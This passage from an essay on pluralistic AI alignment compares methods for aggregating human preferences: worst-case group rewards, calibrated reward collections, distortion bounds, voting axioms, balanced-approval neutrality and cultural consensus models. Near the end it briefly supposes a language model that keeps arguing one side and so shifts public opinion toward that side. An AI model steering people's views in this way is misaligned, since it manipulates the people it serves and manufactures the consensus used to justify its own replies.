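In their first experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. GPT-2 trained on a pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the worst-case method produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles preferences that no reply can satisfy together, such as supporting and opposing car-free streets.

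The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger language model, and users simulated by GPT-4. As the ratio of majority to minority grew from 1:1 to 10:1, the pooled reward function's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70.4% to 42.0%, worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's. The first number in each cell is for the majority and the second for the minority, although the groups are equal in size at 1:1.

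| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
| Pooled reward, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Worst-case rule | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

The worst-case rule's win rate for the minority is 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the 10:1 pooled model's. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting their mixture to groups of equal size, so the 1:1 pooled model is the fairer comparison, and there the gain is 2 to 8 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

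The method works less well for small groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that the minority's results got worse once it made up less than about 20% of the population. A group's reward function can be badly wrong if it is based on data from only a few members, and the worst-case rule then protects a preference that the group doesn't have.

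To address this, Mukherjee and colleagues learn a small set of shared traits from everyone's comparisons and describe each group by a weighted combination of them. If the reward function uses 4,096 features and there are eight traits, the minority's data only have to determine seven free weights instead of 4,096 coefficients. They report win rates up to 20% higher than with the original method in tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue.

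This method should work well if the minority weighs familiar considerations differently, but the shared traits may not include something that hardly anyone else cares about. It also assumes that the developer knows each rater's group or can find it by clustering, which is harder for small groups.

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, the worst-off group is the one whose ideal distribution over replies is the most spread out (has the highest entropy). Careless raters also look as if they have no strong preferences, so the worst-case rule could end up protecting them unless the mixture accounts for competence.

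### Matching shares without finding groups

Matching shares seems to require only the pooled percentages. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues develop the approach mentioned earlier, in which the fraction of reward functions favouring one reply over another matches the fraction of raters who do. They call a collection of reward functions with this property pairwise calibrated, and measure a collection's error by the average squared difference between the two fractions.

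Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally intractable in general, but an approximate one can be small. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. In practice, they add reward functions one at a time, each trained to reduce the remaining error. These collections matched raters' percentages better than the best possible single reward function.

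But calibrated collections can lead to very different behaviour. These two both imply that 60% of people prefer P to Q, 60% prefer P to R, and 60% prefer R to Q, which is close to the true percentages in the running example:

| Collection | Rankings and their weights | Replies if the model samples a ranking and gives its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| First | P, R, Q (60%); Q, R, P (40%) | P 60%, Q 40% |
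| Second | R, P, Q (40%); Q, P, R (40%); P, R, Q (20%) | R 40%, Q 40%, P 20% |

The second collection gives the most popular view only 20% of the time and the compromise, which neither group likes best, 40% of the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many collections fit the same percentages and that theirs may not correspond to real groups. That is acceptable if a developer wants some variety in the replies, but representing people's actual favourites requires rater codes or rankings.

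Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove outliers, which are reward functions that disagree with randomly chosen raters much more often than the best single function does. Removing them reduces calibration only slightly and could prevent the model from expressing views that most people would find extreme. But this definition identifies unpopular views, whether or not they are harmful. If the collection is perfectly calibrated and the limit on disagreement is twice the lowest possible level, a group that opposes the majority on everything counts as an outlier when it makes up less than a third of the population.

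### How much average welfare comparisons can guarantee

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a method can fall short of the best average utility when it sees only comparisons. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(\beta[u(A) - u(B)])$, with the same $\beta$ for everybody. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average it achieves, in the worst possible population. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

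$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}.$$

The running example fits this setting with $\beta = 4$ and utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, for which the bound is 2.07. To see where the loss comes from, suppose 9.4% of people have a utility of 1 for one special reply and 0 for all others, while the remaining 90.6% have a utility of 0 for the special reply and 0.05 for each of the others. The smaller group nearly always chooses the special reply and the larger group leans only slightly against it, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special reply's average utility is 0.094 and the others' is 0.045, but the percentages don't show which reply is special. Several comparisons from each person could show this.

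Pooled RLHF can do worse than this bound. Without a penalty for moving away from the original language model, its distortion is at most the square of the bound, or 4.3 for $\beta = 4$. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially in $\beta$. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, one reply appears in most comparisons, but the original model almost never writes it. Fitting those comparisons makes the pooled reward rank the two replies the model does write in the wrong order, and training then pushes the model towards the worse one.

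Nash learning from human feedback always achieves the bound. It finds a distribution over replies that no other permitted distribution beats in more than half of comparisons. In the running example, this means always giving P, which beats both alternatives. The method is therefore optimal for the average in the worst case, but it doesn't help group 2. The guarantee also depends on everyone having the same $\beta$. This assumption makes rewards comparable by treating people who choose more consistently as caring more.

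Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to steering. Their algorithm learns one model that adapts its replies to a user's groups, and the same bound holds within every group at once, even if groups overlap. Each group's benchmark is the best fixed distribution for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite reply that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The groups must be chosen in advance and known when the model replies, so using latent groups would add errors from guessing each user's membership.

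### Requirements that any rule should meet

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) check reward functions against two requirements from voting theory instead of measuring welfare. Pareto optimality requires that if everybody prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply should get the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward function can produce that ranking, the rewards should follow it.

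They study rewards that are weighted sums of a reply's features, and prove that the Bradley–Terry fit and a wide class of similar methods can violate both requirements. For example, suppose three replies differ in their support for car-free streets and in clarity. For 60% of raters, the reward is support plus 0.1 times clarity, and for the other 40% it is 0.1 times clarity minus support. Each rater always chooses the reply with the higher reward by their own formula.

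| Reply | Support | Clarity | Reward for 60% | Reward for 40% | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.54 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.6 | −1.4 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every comparison splits 60–40, so the best pooled fit puts B's reward halfway between A's and C's. But B has three-quarters of A's support, so a weighted sum can lower B's reward to the halfway point only by giving clarity a negative weight. The fitted weights are 0.27 for support and −0.14 for clarity. If two new replies take the same stance, the pooled model gives the less clear one a higher reward, although every rater would choose the clearer one.

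Ge and colleagues design a rule that meets both requirements, based on Copeland's method of ranking options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a newer result that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss also works. These fixes are worthwhile, since a model should not penalise a quality that everybody values, but they don't settle what to do about groups. In the running example, majority consistency requires the ranking P, R, Q, which is group 1's ranking.

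More detailed features would have avoided the mistake about clarity, but Dong and colleagues argue that such features have a drawback. They split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. Embedding loss comes from features too coarse to distinguish replies that people rate differently. Agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that no single scale can represent. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three replies, from best to worst, as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two-thirds of people prefer reply 1 to reply 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. No set of reward scores can reproduce this cycle. Coarser features can hide a cycle by treating two of the replies as identical, and finer features expose it.

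In experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, total loss was often lowest with features of intermediate detail. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward function, though, finer features can't raise the best total loss, because the function can ignore the extra information. The agreement cost can also be low when people disagree, as in the running example, where the pooled model predicts every percentage to within two points.

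### Equal approval

All these rules use preferences between replies, which on a political question largely reflect people's positions. But someone can oppose a position and still approve of how a reply presents it. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) uses this distinction to define neutrality. A reply is neutral if the percentage of people who say it fairly includes their perspective is the same on both sides and as high as possible. This criterion, which Stray calls maximum equal approval, uses each group's approval rate and doesn't add up the groups' rewards.

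Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define it more formally. They consider only replies for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, and choose the one with the smallest difference between the two sides' approval. They tested this by asking 7,434 Americans for their positions on four of 20 disputed issues and their opinion of one AI reply on each. The table gives average approval across the issues, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

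| Reply | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6's default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced replies lowered each side's approval by only about 0.06 compared with a reply that argued that side's case, and they came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. This is strong evidence that people who disagree about a policy can approve of the same reply. The result doesn't hold equally across issues, however, and on abortion the conservative side's approval fell by 26 points when the reply included the other view.

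Equal approval still requires comparing people's answers. If one side distrusts AI and rates every reply low, equalising approval means favouring that side's arguments, and a side could exploit this by withholding approval. Someone also has to define the sides. Stray and colleagues used a standard survey question for each issue, though latent groups could be used instead, and they limited the test to disputes about values. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality is unattainable and compares eight ways to approximate it, each with different drawbacks for qualities such as safety, clarity and fairness.

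### What AI companies document

Companies say they use public input mainly to write rules, rather than to model groups of people. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project involving Anthropic, collected views on Polis, a platform where participants vote on one another's statements. The project turned the results into a written constitution and trained a language model to follow it. Polis also sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes, so this project comes closest of these to a latent-group method, but the model learned from the written principles.

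OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. It reports that they largely agreed with the Spec, and that it made some changes where they didn't. OpenAI itself decided which disagreements should change the text. As the consensus tests showed, overall agreement can be high even when people are sharply divided on a few questions.

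Several companies test their own models for political bias. Stray and colleagues criticise the tests by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic for revealing little about their methods, considering only the American liberal–conservative divide, and not asking people to judge the models' replies. The tests also matter commercially because the White House has required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors since July 2025.

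No company appears to have documented training a released model on a mixture of latent groups with an explicit rule for combining them. Written rules have the advantage that the public can read and dispute them, whereas few people could object to a value of $p$ or a zero point they have never heard of. But a written rule that a model should be balanced doesn't specify which views to include or how much space to give each. If the company then trains the model on pooled comparisons, the Borda count may determine both.

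## Judging what a fitted consensus or group represents

Any rule for acting on several groups' values relies on estimates with names like "competence", "consensus" and "group", and readers can easily take these names to mean more than the calculations support.

### Competence as conformity

CCT infers what people know from how much they agree, which requires an assumption about why they agree. Romney and colleagues assume that two people's answers correspond to the extent that each person's answers correlate with "the truth". Their example is that tennis players agree about the game more than non-players do because the players have learned the same rules.

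The inference fails if the agreement has another cause. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes panels of four personas for each of 20 countries, with a single language model playing every persona. Each panel answered 310 moral dilemmas. The median ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second was 23.3 with one language model and 22.2 with another, and every panel passed the usual threshold of 3. The paper concludes that the personas share one coherent consensus. The result is good evidence that the panels had not split into unrelated caricatures, which was the purpose of the test. But four personas played by one language model would probably agree whether or not they had captured anything about the country. If all pairs match equally often on two-option questions, a panel of four passes when each pair matches more than two-thirds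 of the time. Here they matched about 95% of the time.

When the questions are about values, there may be no outside truth to explain the agreement, and competence then measures conformity to the group. Suppose a survey has 20 true–false statements about how a chatbot should behave. One rater agrees with the group's key on 14 and firmly rejects it on six. A second has views on only eight, all of which match the key, and guesses the other 12, getting six matches. Both match the key 70% of the time, which gives each a competence of 0.4. A rater with a competence of 0.9 gets about 3.5 times as much weight as either. If the survey were repeated, the first rater would give the same 20 answers, while the second would repeat only about 14.

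Romney and colleagues knew that their method works badly for people who "know" incorrect answers. They thought this was probably a good feature, because a coherent culture in which everyone has an idiosyncratic view makes no theoretical sense. They also wrote that "preference" data needs other kinds of models.

The best reply to this objection is that the key and the competences describe only a group's views, not what is right. Romney and colleagues mention a study that used people's agreement with shared values about disciplining children to predict which families used corporal punishment. Such a prediction can succeed whether or not the shared values are good.

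This reply works well if raters were asked what most people think, as they were in the survey about feeling loved. If they were asked for their own views, low competence shows only that a rater's view is unusual.

The word "competence" also makes it easy to mistake description for approval. Aunger objects that the competent informant becomes an ideal, someone with virtues such as intelligence and experience who shows how people ought to behave. Aunger adds that every new belief starts with one person. The first people in a community to object to beating children would have had low competence scores on questions about discipline, so a vote weighted by competence would have given their answers the least weight.

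### From what a group holds to what a model should do

A developer who trains a language model to follow an answer key is relying on an argument with two premises:

1. This group holds that the model should do X.
2. On questions of this kind, the model should do what this group holds.

Together, the two premises imply that the model should do X. CCT can support the first premise, but no amount of agreement establishes the second. *Carefully Considering Culture* uses competence as a descriptive measure of how closely a language model matches a human consensus. Anyone who treats a higher score as an improvement also accepts the second premise.

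One defence of the second premise is that a group is likely to be right, but that depends on how often its members are right. If 25 people independently answer two-option questions, the majority is right 98% of the time when each person is right 70% of the time, but only 2% of the time when each is right 30% of the time. Any two people agree 58% of the time in both cases, so we can't tell from agreement which case applies, and for disputes about values there is no list of true answers to check against.

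The consensus can go against the people who know better. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that most raters may be insensitive to certain kinds of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes. Suppose ten raters each have a competence of 0.8, and three recognise a phrase as antisemitic while seven see nothing wrong with it. The 1986 model would give "harmless" a probability above 99.9%, even though the three may be the only ones who know what the phrase means. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people whom a harm affects most, out of fairness and because they tend to know more about it.

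A second defence is that the group has a right to decide, even if it decides badly. This is plausible for a city's residents voting about their streets, but much less so for a few thousand people recruited by a data-labelling company, unless some public body has given them that role.

A third defence appeals to welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that an AI system and all the people it serves maximise expected utility and share the same factual beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

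$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that an impartial person should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. That is a moral argument, and it also requires utilities that can be compared between people, which comparisons of replies don't provide.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject aggregate preferences as the goal but still find them useful as evidence of what people care about. They distinguish a procedure for combining answers from the standard that makes an outcome right. A developer could therefore use majority voting because it works well in practice, without believing that the majority is right by definition.

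### Choices without reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept, because it records only that one option is better than another in some respect. Without knowing why a person prefers an option, we can't reliably predict what they would think of a new one.

Suppose two raters, Dina and Emil, judge the three replies about car-free streets. Dina wants the city centre to be busier and supports car-free streets because they attract visitors. Emil wants it to be quieter and supports them because they remove traffic, although he dislikes the crowds. Each reply has a score $t$ for how much traffic its policy would remove and a score $v$ for how many visitors it would attract, both relative to R. Dina's reward is $2v$ and Emil's is $4t - 2v$. A new reply, S, recommends night markets on the existing car-free streets.

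| Reply | Traffic removed | Visitors attracted | Dina's reward | Emil's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (broad expansion) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| R (expansion with exemptions) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q (streets open to cars) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| S (night markets) | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

Dina and Emil have identical rewards for P, R and Q, so a mixture would place both in group 1, however many times they compared these replies. Their choices also fit any reward function whose weights on $t$ and $v$ add up to 2. A penalty on large weights would set both weights to 1. S would then have a reward of 1, and the model would predict a 73% probability that each rater prefers S to R. The true probabilities are 88% for Dina and 12% for Emil.

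Collecting comparisons in which traffic and visitors vary separately would solve the problem here, so the objection doesn't rule out learning from choices. But someone has to realise that crowds matter before they know to include replies that differ in this way.

Asking raters for their reasons can help. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), raters select and rank the values behind their answers. Under the project's quality rules, a rater's rankings should not consistently follow the order in which the values are displayed, and the rater's personal and cultural perspectives should be highly similar in no more than 80% of samples. The second rule discourages people from copying one answer into the other, but it could also exclude someone who sincerely agrees with their culture. Stated reasons may not be what caused a choice, but they can still show a developer which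 justification the rater endorses.

Reward functions also have a problem with options that people can't compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher wage in the secure country should make the person prefer it, but the person may still prefer neither.

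Suppose a rater chooses between a reply recommending the secure country and one recommending the democratic country, and picks each half of the time. After the secure country's wages rise, the rater still picks each half of the time, but prefers the higher-wage version to the original 90% of the time. No Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce all three figures. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts that the rater will pick the higher-wage version over the original 76% of the time and over the democratic country 64% of the time.

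A mixture of single judgements could match the figures exactly, with one group always putting freedom first and another always putting security first. But it would represent one person torn between the two as two people with firm opinions. Letting raters say they can't compare two replies would avoid this.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward scale is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel or solving mathematics homework, where people willingly trade one value against another. Their objection to it is strongest for general assistants, which must also respond to hard personal choices. They think a good assistant should recognise such a choice as hard and help the person make an informed decision, without pretending to know which option is best.

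They also argue that raters usually judge whether a reply meets a standard for its role, such as following instructions or avoiding harm, so their answers shouldn't be read as general preferences. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. A developer would learn from this what users enjoy, but not whether they think the model should write the stories, or whether copyright holders have a legitimate objection. A mixture model fitted to these answers would produce groups that differ in what they enjoy. It could produce different groups, or none, if users were asked what a model ought to do.

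Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards that the people affected have negotiated for its role. This deals with the copyright case better than counting preferences does, but negotiators still need to know where people disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow standards that people would hypothetically agree on, so that people don't have to negotiate constantly. Someone then has to predict what people would agree on, and that prediction could be wrong in the same ways as a fitted consensus.

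### Summaries and communities

Mixture models usually place each rater in one group. Gürkan and Suchow, who call their groups cultures, concede that this is a simplification. People belong to several cultures at once, follow different norms in different settings, and change over time.

If views on cars, schools and policing each independently divide a population in two, there are eight possible combinations. Ten such divisions produce 1,024. A model with three or four groups has to leave out most of these divisions, so people in the same group may disagree about something that matters a great deal to them.

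The answer key may not describe many of the group's members either. If 70% of a group endorses each of 20 answers, and each endorsement is independent of the others, only about one member in 1,250 endorses all 20, and about one in 28 endorses at least 18. The key accurately summarizes the group's view on each question, but hardly anyone holds the full set of answers. This problem is separate from the instability that Aunger found when the sample changed.

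A latent group also lacks much of what makes a community. Members of a trade union or a congregation know that they belong, have ways of deciding the organisation's position, and can choose someone to speak for it. Group 2 in the car-free streets example is a set of raters, about 40% of the total, who give similar answers. It has no official position, and it can't accept a compromise or object to how it is described. If a developer invites a motorists' association to speak for group 2, the association may represent only some of the raters in that group.

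People can have a common interest without forming a community. Left-handed people have no shared outlook or leader, but a tool designer should still check whether they can use the tool. Similarly, a fitted group could show a developer that a model's replies annoy a set of people whom no organisation represents. That is a good use for a group if it passes the statistical checks. But fitting a group doesn't give the developer anyone's consent, so a developer who needs agreement has to ask actual people.

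*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so satisfying the preferences they express now can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Suppose a language model always argues for P, and each year this persuades 5% of the remaining members of group 2 to join group 1. After ten years, group 2 would have shrunk from 40% to 24% of people. An analyst who refitted the mixture would correctly find more support for P, but the model would have produced some of the support that seemed to justify its replies. Repeated surveys can detect the shift, but deciding whether the persuasion was legitimate requires judging how the model changed people's minds.

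### Missing people and strategic answers

No model can find a group whose members are absent from the data, and finding a small group that does take part requires a large sample. Anders and colleagues reported that their rating-scale model could recover a group of six raters under ideal conditions. A random sample needs about 1,050 people to have a 95% chance of including at least six members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. If members are only a fifth as likely as others to take part, the sample needs about 5,200 people.

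Sample size matters only once someone has chosen a population. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) considers several ways to define that population, including users, study participants, poll respondents and anyone who wants to report a problem. Records of use show what people do with AI in real situations, but they leave out everyone who is affected without using it. For example, people may use a chatbot to help decide the future of a street where some residents never use one.

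Dai thinks polls are useful for coarse judgements. One talk at a workshop Dai organised opened with poll results in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Polling a different group could therefore reverse the apparent consensus. Studies can ask more precise questions, but Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 American states. Researchers at the workshop were unsure how this affects who takes part.

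*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting individual reports from the public about AI systems already in use. These reports could reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a survey. They wouldn't give reliable group shares, because people with a complaint have more reason to report. They would also rarely contain the shared items that CCT needs. Their best use may be to suggest questions for a later survey of a defined population.

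People who do take part may answer strategically. The rater in the earlier example, who rejects the group's key on six of 20 statements, may care about only one of the six. By pretending to agree on the other five, the rater would match the key on 19 statements. This would raise their competence from 0.4 to 0.9 and give their answer on the one that matters to them about 3.5 times as much weight.

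A mixture model has a different weakness. If six raters can be enough to form a group, six people who agree on their answers beforehand might create one. They would have a reason to do this if the developer had promised to include every group's view in the AI's replies. A minimum group share would make such collusion harder, but it would also exclude sincere small groups.

Gürkan and Suchow say that how well their model resists such manipulation is an open question. They note that people may be more likely to answer honestly if they don't know how the model combines answers, but they also say that methods that are harder to manipulate are needed. Relying on secrecy would conflict with accountability. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, which is about using AI to summarise what citizens tell governments, argues that people should be able to contest how a summary represents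 them. That is difficult if they don't know how the summary was made.

### Whether pooling avoids these problems

Defenders of mixture models can reply that a pooled reward function has most of the same problems and hides them. It also depends on who took part and what they were asked, records no reasons, rewards strategic answers, and combines preferences by a rule that few developers choose deliberately. Reboot Democracy similarly argues that every act of compressing public comments determines what becomes visible and what disappears.

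The car-free streets example supports this defence, because the pooled rewards hide the 40% of raters who strongly prefer Q. A mixture shows that these people exist and roughly how many there are, so a developer who ignores them does so knowingly.

But mixtures, unlike pooling, require an analyst to choose the number of groups, describe them and perhaps decide which group a user belongs to. Mistakes in these choices can cause new harms. A mixture might treat six colluding raters as a group and include their viewpoint in every reply, whereas a pooled model would give them only the influence of six people. Telling the public that it consists of two camps could also encourage people to see one another that way, even if most are somewhere in between.

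The defence therefore justifies using mixtures to look for disagreement that a pooled model hides, but it doesn't give the groups any authority over what a language model should do. It also depends on the company disclosing the groups, the sample and the rule for combining the groups. Otherwise, a member of group 2 has no better chance of objecting to a mixture than to a pooled reward function.
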